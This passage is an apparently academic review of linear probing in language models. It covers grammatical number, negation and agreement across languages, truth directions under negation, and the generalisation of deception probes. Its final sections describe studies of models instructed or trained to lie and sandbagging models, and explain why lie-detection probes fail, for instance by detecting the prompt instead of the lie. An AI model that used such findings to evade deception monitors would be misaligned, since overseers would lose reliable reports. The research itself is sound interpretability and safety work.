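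That figure doesn't rule out sharing between unrelated grammatical properties, because a neuron could contribute to tense in one sentence and to negation in another without contributing to both at once. Other evidence suggests that neurons have few roles overall. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) grouped each neuron's activations by their role in the computation. They found that most neurons in a Qwen model had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several unrelated roles.

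Researchers have not settled the question. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still described neurons as contributing to several features in a context-dependent way. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, so studying neurons directly is at least practical.

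If neurons mostly have one function, arbitrary mixing is a less likely explanation for overlap between neurons. The overlap between types of agreement fits this well, since a neuron that detects a mismatch in number could serve several types and still have one function. A neuron that served both tense and negation would be more surprising. However, the agreement study did not select neurons in this sense, so the overlap it found could still come from different neurons that add to the same positions.

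Shared directions require similar caution, because two behaviours can depend on the same direction without having a concept in common. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so such cases may be rare among the directions that probes find. Conversely, in Mueller and colleagues' steering experiments, properties with clean separate readouts still affected each other.

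## Does one property keep the same direction across word classes and languages?

A property doesn't always keep the same direction. In BERT, a probe that reads grammatical number from nouns fails on verbs, although both have the labels "singular" and "plural". Negation and agreement carry over fairly well between languages, but unevenly. Transfer can be poor even when the property stays the same, so a tense probe's failure on negation is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in the model. A transfer score therefore doesn't directly measure how related two properties are.

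### Number in nouns and verbs

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, trained linear probes on BERT's vectors for single words in Wikipedia sentences. One probe separated singular nouns from plural ones ("boy" from "boys"), and another separated singular verbs from plural ones ("goes" from "go"). Within its own word class, each probe removed nearly all uncertainty about number at every layer. But the two probes' directions were roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly perpendicular in the later ones.

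At the lower layer, the noun probe systematically gave verbs the wrong number, and the verb probe did the same to nouns. Lasri and colleagues suggest that ambiguous words may cause this. "Hit" is singular as a noun but plural as a verb ("they hit"). Before BERT mixes in any context, both uses have the same vector, so a probe that is right about the noun must be wrong about the verb. The ending "-s" could have a similar effect, since it marks the plural in "keys" and the singular in "goes".

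A single probe trained on nouns and verbs together nevertheless classified both perfectly, at least in layers that use context. This is possible even if the noun and verb directions are far apart. Suppose singular and plural form round clouds four standard deviations apart in each word class, and the joint probe points halfway between the two directions. The AUROC values are then:

| Angle between noun and verb directions | Noun probe tested on verbs | Joint probe tested on either class |
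| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 60° | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 120° | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 150° | 0.01 | 0.77 |

The joint probe does well unless nouns and verbs have nearly opposite directions for number, so its success is weak evidence that they share a direction. Only the frozen probes can test whether they do.

Lasri and colleagues also tested which directions BERT uses. They hid the verb in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and measured how often BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". They used iterative nullspace projection to remove number information from either the subject noun or the hidden verb's position. Removing noun directions from the noun lowered accuracy by 22 to 32 points in layers 0 to 6, but did not lower it from layer 9 onward. Removing the hidden verb's own directions lowered accuracy by 23 to 33 points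 in the last three layers, and by very little before layer 9.

Removing verb directions from the noun did no harm, nor did removing noun directions from the hidden verb. This control is stricter than removing random directions because the swapped directions do encode number, but for the other word class.

To choose between "goes" and "go", BERT has to pass the subject's number on to the verb's position. So two representations can be directly linked in the model's computation and still have different directions. The same could be true of tense and negation, in which case a frozen probe trained on one could score 0.5 on the other even if the model regularly computed one from the other.

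### Scores below chance

A score well below chance is evidence of a reversed link. If a probe trained on nouns gave the wrong grammatical number for 90% of verbs, reversing its answers would make it right for 90% of them. Reversing the answers of a probe that scored 50% would still give 50%, so that score is not evidence of a link.

Averaging over layers can hide this difference, as averaging over tenses can. A noun probe with an AUROC of 0.1 on verbs in an early layer and 0.9 in a late one would average 0.5. Averaging over word groups can do the same if the score reverses only for ambiguous words. Reporting the scores separately, or averaging their distances from 0.5 as Klein does, avoids the problem.

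For number, the sign of the link is also informative, because "singular" means the same for nouns and verbs. The pairing of labels is arbitrary for tense and negation, but a change of sign between layers or datasets is still informative if the pairing stays fixed.

### Negation in several languages

Languages mark negation differently. English uses "not", French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, and Vietnamese puts "không" before it. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* tested whether six models represent these forms along a common direction. For English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, the researchers took 150 pairs such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They averaged the differences between the two representations in each pair to get a mass-mean direction for each language.

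They then added or subtracted a direction while the model translated a sentence. A trial counted as a success only if the translation gained or lost its negation, stayed in the intended language, and kept the rest of its content. The English direction added negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed it in 77% to 99%, depending on the model and the language. Random directions of the same length typically added it in 0% of cases and removed it in at most 8%.

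Because this experiment steers the models, it tests whether they use the direction as well as whether a probe can read it. The direction also isn't tied to the word "not". In 44 cases, the models had translated a negated Chinese sentence using an antonym or a word with a negative prefix, such as "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases, for example by turning "unwilling" into "want".

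Some combinations worked much less well. The French direction added negation to Vietnamese sentences in only 45% to 81% of cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, it removed negation from 43% of English sentences and 49% of Chinese ones. Even for a property with nearly the same meaning across languages, the result depends on the language pair and the model. Li and Kim's grammaticality probes also transferred unevenly from English to other languages.

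The steering was also two to six times as strong as the natural difference between negated and affirmative sentences, so it shows that the models respond to this direction, but not how much they rely on it at its usual strength.

Another limitation is that the automatic check on short sentences required only a rough overlap in wording, so a change of tense could have passed. However, human judges reviewed 800 outputs from Gemma-3-4B for changes in content and rejected only one that the check had accepted, so side effects like those in Klerings and colleagues' tense experiments were probably rare in those outputs.

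After the researchers corrected a distortion in the Gemma models, the directions from different languages had cosines of 0.48 to 0.82. In Gemma-3-4B, a single position in the vector accounted for 86% to 93% of each direction's squared length. The average cosine between languages was 0.96 with that position and 0.64 without it. Setting the position to zero changed the steering success rates by only 0.4 percentage points on average. A cosine of 0.96 between two probes could therefore come almost entirely from a position unrelated to the property.

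### Rotations between sentence embeddings

Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, studied negation in sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as a single vector. They scaled these vectors to length 1, placing them on a sphere. For each sentence and its negation, they rotated the affirmative vector to a fixed reference point, applied the same rotation to the negated vector, and recorded the shift between the two. They averaged these shifts to get a general shift for negation. To predict the vector for a new sentence's negation, they rotated the average shift from the reference point to that sentence's position and applied it.

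The tests covered seven languages, including Tamil, Thai and Zulu, and three embedding models. When the negation shift was learned in one language and applied in the same language or another, the predicted vector had an average cosine of 0.788 with the true negated vector, with a range of 0.686 to 0.918.

This is weaker evidence than the steering results. A sentence and its negation share most of their words, so their vectors may already be similar, and a prediction that left the original sentence's vector unchanged might also get a high cosine. Comparing the score with the cosine between each sentence and its own negation would make it easier to interpret. Politeness, which languages express in very different ways, scored 0.762, so the measure hardly distinguishes it from negation.

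The rotation itself also seems to add little. A simpler method based on average differences scored 0.72 to 0.91 between languages, compared with 0.74 to 0.89 for the rotation method. A single rotation applied to all sentences did much worse, at 0.25 to 0.62.

### Subjects and agreement in several languages

A property's definition can also differ slightly between languages. English treats the lawyer as a subject in both "The lawyer laughed" and "The lawyer chased the dog". In Basque, the lawyer who laughed gets the same case ending as the dog that was chased. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained small multilayer probes on multilingual BERT to tell subjects from objects in sentences that have both. Across 24 languages, probes trained on one language and tested on another averaged 82.6% accuracy.

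They then applied the probes to sentences without an object. Probes trained on Basque, or on Hindi and Urdu, which partly follow the Basque pattern, were more likely to classify the subject of such a sentence as an object, even when tested on a different language. The training data contained no such sentences, so the difference must come from how the model represents nouns in sentences with an object. An accuracy of 82.6% can therefore reflect both a shared distinction and differences specific to each language.

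Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, compared transfer between languages with transfer between properties. They used pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", where the next word should be "is" or "are". They trained a direction a of length 1 so that exchanging the two sentences' positions along it changes the model's prediction:

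h′ = h₁ + (a·h₂ − a·h₁) a

Here h₁ is the representation from the first sentence and h₂ the one from the second. Everything perpendicular to a stays as it was.

They learned such directions for number agreement, for the gender of pronouns, and for questions such as "I know what she saw", in which "what" is the object of "saw". In four models, a direction learned in one language had a significantly larger effect on the same construction in other languages than on the other two constructions, as we'd expect if the directions are specific to the property. Because the other constructions are also grammatical, this comparison is more demanding than one with random directions.

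The effect was larger between languages with similar grammar. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) also found partial sharing when it traced subject-verb agreement across 29 languages. The parts of the model involved were more similar between languages that mark agreement on the verb.

### When probe quality falls along with transfer

Transfer between less similar languages could also decline because some probes are weak even on their own languages. *The Score Is Not the Structure* examined this with probes for subject-verb agreement in 17 languages, all on one multilingual model. The further apart two languages were grammatically, the worse a probe transferred between them (r = −0.66). But a probe's accuracy on its own language also fell the further that language was from the others (r = −0.74), from 90% in Finnish to 38% in Hindi.

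A weak probe transfers badly even if the model's directions overlap as much as before. Suppose two languages' agreement directions each have a cosine of 0.5 with a third language's direction, and that the classes are again four standard deviations apart. We train a probe for each of the first two and test it on the third. The first probe has a cosine of 0.95 with its own language's direction. The second manages only 0.4, and its error is random:

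| Probe | AUROC on its own language | AUROC on the third language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 0.996 | 0.91 |
| Inaccurate | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The difference between 0.91 and 0.71 looks like a difference in relatedness but comes only from the quality of the probes.

Excluding the four languages whose probes scored at or below chance weakened the correlation between distance and transfer to −0.47. Bad probes may account for some of the original correlation, but those four languages were also among the five most distant, and removing extreme cases tends to weaken a correlation. The study concludes that its data can't separate the two explanations.

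The study also steered each language with the other languages' probe directions, which worked better than random directions in 223 of the 272 ordered language pairs. The advantage seemed to shrink with distance (r = −0.22). A test that treats the 17 languages as the units gives a p-value of 0.155 for this trend. Treating all 272 pairs as independent would give 0.0006, but they aren't independent, because each language appears in 32 of them.

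This differs from the result of Boguraev and colleagues, who found that interventions worked less well between dissimilar languages. They trained their directions to change the model's output and used the best layer for each position. *The Score Is Not the Structure* used probe directions from a single middle layer, so it may have missed an effect that their method could detect.

In a transfer matrix for different properties, the diagonal contains each probe's score on its own property. Comparing two rows is safe only if their diagonal scores are about equally good; it isn't enough for both to be above chance. Significance tests for trends across the matrix should treat each property, rather than each cell, as one unit.

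### New words and the position of the probe

A high score on the diagonal isn't always enough. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell who did what to whom. The doctor is the agent in "The doctor treated the nurse" and the grammatical patient in "The nurse treated the doctor". At the end of the sentence, the probes were 97.5% to 98.9% accurate on familiar word pairs in three models.

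They then trained on two word pairs, such as doctor/nurse and teacher/student, and tested on a third, such as driver/passenger. Accuracy was about 0.28 at the end of the sentence, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.59 to 0.64 at the word for the person in question. Within the same model, the property's direction therefore seems to reverse at one position and transfer modestly at another.

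Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the probing setup because it appeared in every part of the representation they tested, including random subspaces. That argument isn't conclusive, since a random subspace would also preserve some of a real reversal. A better reason to attribute it to the setup is that the correct label at the final full stop depends on which of the two people the researchers chose as the target, and nothing in the sentence marks that choice. The label has a clear meaning at the target's own word, but not at the full stop. A probe can learn there that "doctor treats nurse" is a positive example, but this doesn't determine whether "driver thanks passenger" or "passenger thanks driver" should be.

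This explains why the probe at the end of the sentence has no general rule to transfer. It doesn't fully explain why the score was so far below 0.5. Although each model processed 2,400 sentences, there were only three word pairs, so the test of transfer to new words had just three independent cases. A few accidental similarities between the pairs could push the average well away from chance.

The positive result at the target's word is also uncertain. In Qwen3.6-27B, a probe on a random 16-dimensional subspace scored 0.71 on new pairs, compared with 0.59 for a probe on the full representation. The full representation contains more information, but it also gives a probe more ways to learn details of the training words.

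A transfer matrix should therefore use new words on the diagonal too. Otherwise, a property whose probe has only learned about particular words can look perfectly readable yet fail to transfer. The position matters just as much. If a researcher reads tense at the verb and negation at the full stop, a low or reversed score could come from the change of position. Testing the tense probe on tense at the full stop would show whether it still works there.

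## Why does negation disturb probes for truth, and what follows for deception probes?

Negation disturbs a truth probe when the probe has learned to detect whether the things in a statement belong together, rather than whether the statement is true. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" both pair a city with its own country, but only the first is true. Marks and Tegmark call the feature such a probe would detect "close association".

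If every training statement is affirmative, truth and association agree on all of them, so the labels can't tell the probe which one to learn. Its score on negated statements then depends on how strongly the model represents each. Suppose a representation has only two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 if the city and country belong together and −2 if they don't. Two mass-mean probes would give these scores, up to scale:

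| Statement | Truth | Representation | Probe trained on affirmative statements | Probe trained on both kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France. | true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia. | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained on affirmative statements has an AUROC of 1 on those statements and 0 on negated ones. If the number for association were 0.5 or −0.5, the same training would produce a probe with an AUROC of 1 on both. If truth and association were equally strong, the AUROC on negated statements would be 0.5. When a probe is trained on both kinds of statement, association cancels out.

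The last column requires the model to have already combined association with negation. The truth of a negated statement depends on both together, and a linear probe can't compute that combination from two separate features. If a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements also works on new topics, that is good evidence that the model represents something closer to truth.

### The first failures under negation

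Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier methods for reading truth from activations and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". One of them, a small multilayer probe by Azaria and Mitchell, lost roughly 20% of its accuracy when the statements contained negations, according to the summary in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025).

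Marks and Tegmark then looked for features that could mislead a probe in this way, such as text probability. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words. For the negated versions it was −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where the correlation was negative. Adding negated statements to the training data improved transfer, mainly to other negated statements.

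Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared some of these transfers with what wording alone can achieve. Garg trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of the same statements, without using a language model, and tested them on the same new datasets. These are the accuracies, with chance at 0.50:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
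| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The wording classifier is wrong about every "smaller than" statement. It probably learned which numbers are large, a rule that gives the right answer for "x is larger than y" and the wrong answer for "x is smaller than y". The 13B probe's accuracy of 0.07 is so close to zero that the probe may have learned little else. The negated cities dataset repeats every pair of city and country with the label reversed, so a classifier that has memorised the pairs will score below chance there too. The accuracy of such classifiers is therefore a relevant baseline for transfer across negation, alongside chance.

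The last two rows are the best evidence for a representation of truth. A probe can't use wording there, and relying on association would push its score on negated translations below 0.50. The first row is harder to explain, because the larger model did much worse than the smaller one.

### Two directions that change with depth

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that models have two truth-related directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. The other separates affirmative statements correctly but reverses true and false for negated ones, as the association feature does in the toy case. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two.

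The mixture depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both kinds of statement.

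The two directions account for this change. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues did their analysis, each explained about 33%. In later layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition within the model rather than a fixed property of truth directions. A researcher who tested only layer 7 would therefore conclude that the model has no general truth direction, while testing only layer 25 might not reveal the problem with negation.

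Further training can change the sign as well. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had fine-tuned on example dialogues. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements gave these results on negated ones, with Laubrock's sensitivity scores converted to AUROC:

| Model | Base version | After fine-tuning |
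| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.16 | 0.98 |

Fine-tuning also improved the models' own answers about negated statements. The Apertus base model tended to rank false statements above true ones (AUROC 0.27), but after fine-tuning its answers were perfect. Laubrock suggests that the base models' answers followed the association between city and country, but did not test this statement by statement.

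Laubrock also found that probes trained on the negated statements had an AUROC of 1 in all six base models, and concluded that truth was available in the representations even where the answers were wrong. The probe scores don't establish this, because when every statement in a dataset is negated, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting association and labelling the associated statements false. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements and tested on a new topic would be better evidence.

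### Is there one truth direction?

Two 2025 studies seem to disagree about how general truth directions are. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as animals, inventors and chemical elements. They tested each probe on the negated versions of the same statements. They used four types of probe (logistic regression, mass-mean, a support vector machine and a multilayer probe) and eight Llama models, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success:

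| Models | Topics on which probes succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onward, the type of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues therefore argue that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found occurred because weaker models do not represent truth consistently under negation, not because the probes were at fault.

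The comparison between models is broadly convincing, but the threshold for success is very low. An AUROC of 0.51 counts as a success, while 0.05 counts as a failure despite being far more informative. If the six topics were independent, an uninformative probe would succeed on about three of them and fail on all six only once in 64 tries. The result for Llama-2-7B therefore looks more like a reversal than a lack of information.

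Bao and colleagues also tested one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruct version, so a later layer might have given six successes instead of four. As a control, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, and the probes' AUROC on animal statements fell from 1 to between 0.50 and 0.58. This rules out the possibility that the probes produce the distinction by themselves. The control can't show whether the probes detect truth or association, because a model has to learn both from text.

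Azizian and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion using a different label, whether a model's own answer to a question was correct. They trained linear probes to predict this on seven datasets. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes transferred between three datasets of factual questions, but those for biology and arithmetic mostly worked only on their own subject. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the probes for two of the factual datasets, TriviaQA and NQ, had one above 0.7. A probe trained on six datasets together did not do as well on the seventh as a probe trained on the seventh itself.

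The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title is too strong for these cosines, and the failures of transfer are better evidence than the angles. In the round-cloud calculation used earlier, a cosine of 0.5 still gives an AUROC of 0.92 if the classes are four standard deviations apart. The plain cosine also predicted transfer only moderately well in the paper's data, with a correlation of 0.59.

The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Bao and colleagues kept the facts constant and changed the wording. Azizian and colleagues changed the subject and the kind of reasoning, and they labeled whether the model's answer was correct, not whether a statement in the input was true. A probe for correct answers might detect easy questions, for example, and what makes a question easy differs between biology and arithmetic.

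Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile such results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* by testing many kinds of truth in one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments, but scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In expectation-inverted lying, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie.

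A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary truth datasets. The prompt reverses the labels, just as adding "not" to a statement about a city reverses its truth value. A probe that had learned only factual truth from this data would therefore have the wrong sign on the ordinary datasets, so we should expect it to score below chance.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, and Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general truth direction exists. But as with the joint probe for number in nouns and verbs, the datasets need not share a direction for one probe to work on all of them. Even if seven kinds of truth had seven perpendicular directions, with true and false statements six standard deviations apart along each, a probe pointing equally along all seven would have an AUROC of 0.95 on each kind. The transfer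 between the five ordinary kinds of truth is much better evidence of sharing, because those probes were each trained on only one kind.

They also found directions specific to one kind of truth. After they removed four directions learned in the joint training, new probes could still learn each kind of truth from what remained, but these probes fell towards chance on the other kinds. Steering along these specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. The direction that transfers best may therefore not be the one the model uses.

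The prompt also affects the direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that followed a question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the probe directions under the two prompts were almost perpendicular. A probe trained on sums with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the model saw bare statements, but with the question, its average AUROC on the three simplest city tasks was 0.96. The question didn't help with counting tasks, such as judging whether exactly two of five cities are in Germany. These results make it hard to speak of a model's truth direction without naming the layer and the prompt.

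### Deception probes and the instruction to lie

A deception probe is a classifier trained to separate a model's lies from its honest answers. Researchers usually collect lies by instructing the model to lie, which creates a new confound. If every lie follows such an instruction and every honest answer follows a normal question, a probe can separate them by detecting the instruction alone.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct about 12 facts each from geography, science and history, and collected an honest answer and a lie for every fact. Nyoma then trained a linear probe on each subject and tested it on the other two. All six transfer scores were 1.000. But every lie came from the same role-play template, which began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference. The AUROC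 was at least 0.965 at every layer, which fits that explanation. A probe can detect a template in early layers, but in Llama, truth about cities became readable under negation only in the middle layers.

Another of Nyoma's experiments changed both the format of the lies and the model family at once, which required representations that can be compared between models. The average AUROC was 0.821. This is some evidence that the signal is not specific to one template, although lies and honest answers still followed different prompts.

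Transfer is usually far from perfect when the test situation differs more from the training situation. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested it on two datasets about a model that lies about insider trading and a third about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. To find out whether part of the probe transferred better than the whole, they used principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training representations vary along them.

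They kept the first 100 components and searched for a subset that improved the score on the new dataset. The search added one component at a time, and the probe's weights always came from the role-play data. It stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. These are the AUROC values for the two harder datasets:

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on role-play, full representation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
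| Trained on role-play, components chosen by the search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on the new dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

So a few components contain nearly everything that a role-play probe needs for these datasets, and the rest of the probe worsens its performance. Similarly, in the toy example with cities, dropping the association component from the affirmative probe would fix it for negated statements, but we would need labelled negated statements to find out which component to drop. The search also used labels from the new dataset to choose components, so the second row is partly a case of refitted transfer. Yoo and Skapars tested on examples that the search had not used, so a lucky choice of components does not explain the result.

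The method in the third row does not use the new labels. A language model read the role-play examples at both ends of each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it would generalise. For insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap to the search, but for sandbagging it closed only 25%. Ranking components by their weight in the original probe did not help. The parts of a probe that matter most in training are evidently not the parts that transfer best, at least in this one model with one training dataset.

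### Lies of different kinds

Liars' Bench is a collection of honest answers and several kinds of lie from open-weight models. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used it to test probes on four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were small neural networks trained on cases where a system prompt (a general instruction that precedes the conversation) told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. With the most data and full access to the hidden layers, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.99 on new statements of this kind but 0.67 on other kinds of lie.

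Results varied widely around this average. In one of the other settings, the model has to convince someone of the opposite of its established self-description, and AUROC for Llama was only 0.18 lower than on the training task. In another, a user states a harmful intention and the model chooses an answer it would not normally give. AUROC on these lies was close to chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral.

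Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly detect the system prompt. The probes never received its text, but the model had read it, so the hidden states could still reflect it. The probes transferred best to the setting whose system prompts can also instruct the model to lie, which supports this explanation. When the probes could read hidden layers, larger training sets kept raising scores on the training task but lowered the average score on new kinds of lie by about 0.02. More examples with the same confound may make a probe better at using it.

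A direct remedy is to compare lies and honest answers that follow the same prompt, which removes whatever the probe gained from recognising the prompt. This is the same check as scoring a tense probe within each level of negation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight earlier probes it tested failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

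Another way to remove the cue is to train a model to lie without being told to. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors, including two activation probes. Across 31 models, all four detected prompted lies better in the more capable ones. Both probes did much worse on 13 models that were trained to lie this way and verifiably believed the opposite of what they said. The missing instruction may explain this drop, but the training could also have moved the representations away from the directions the probes had learned.

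### Consequences for probes of tense and number

The truth experiments show that a property that never varies in the training data can confound transfer results, even when the test labels are balanced. A tense probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't learn to ignore negation. In the first toy case, where the arrows for tense and negation were 60 degrees apart, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.5 on negation because it had tilted away from the negation arrow. If all its training sentences were affirmative, it wouldn't tilt. It would learn the same direction as the mass-mean probe and score 0.75. The two types of training data would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about transfer in the same model.

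The reversals are less likely to carry over to probes for tense and number. Negating a statement changes whether it is true, but "The editor answered" and "The editor did not answer" are both in the past tense and have a singular subject, so any disturbance would have to come from the form of the words. For example, a tense probe that relies on the main verb's ending would give "did not answer" and "does not answer" the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. A number probe of this kind would fail in the same way on "does not answer" and "do not answer". Neither would systematically give the wrong answer, the way truth probes do in early layers.

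These experiments also don't show whether models represent tense or number along the same direction as negation. They test truth probes on other datasets labelled for truth or lying, much as Li and Kim tested grammaticality probes on other grammatical rules. A truth probe can score low because of a reversed confound, an early layer or a different prompt, even if the model represents truth well. If a tense probe fails on negated sentences, a researcher would have to rule out the same three causes, for example by training on both affirmative and negated sentences and repeating the test at several layers with the same prompt.
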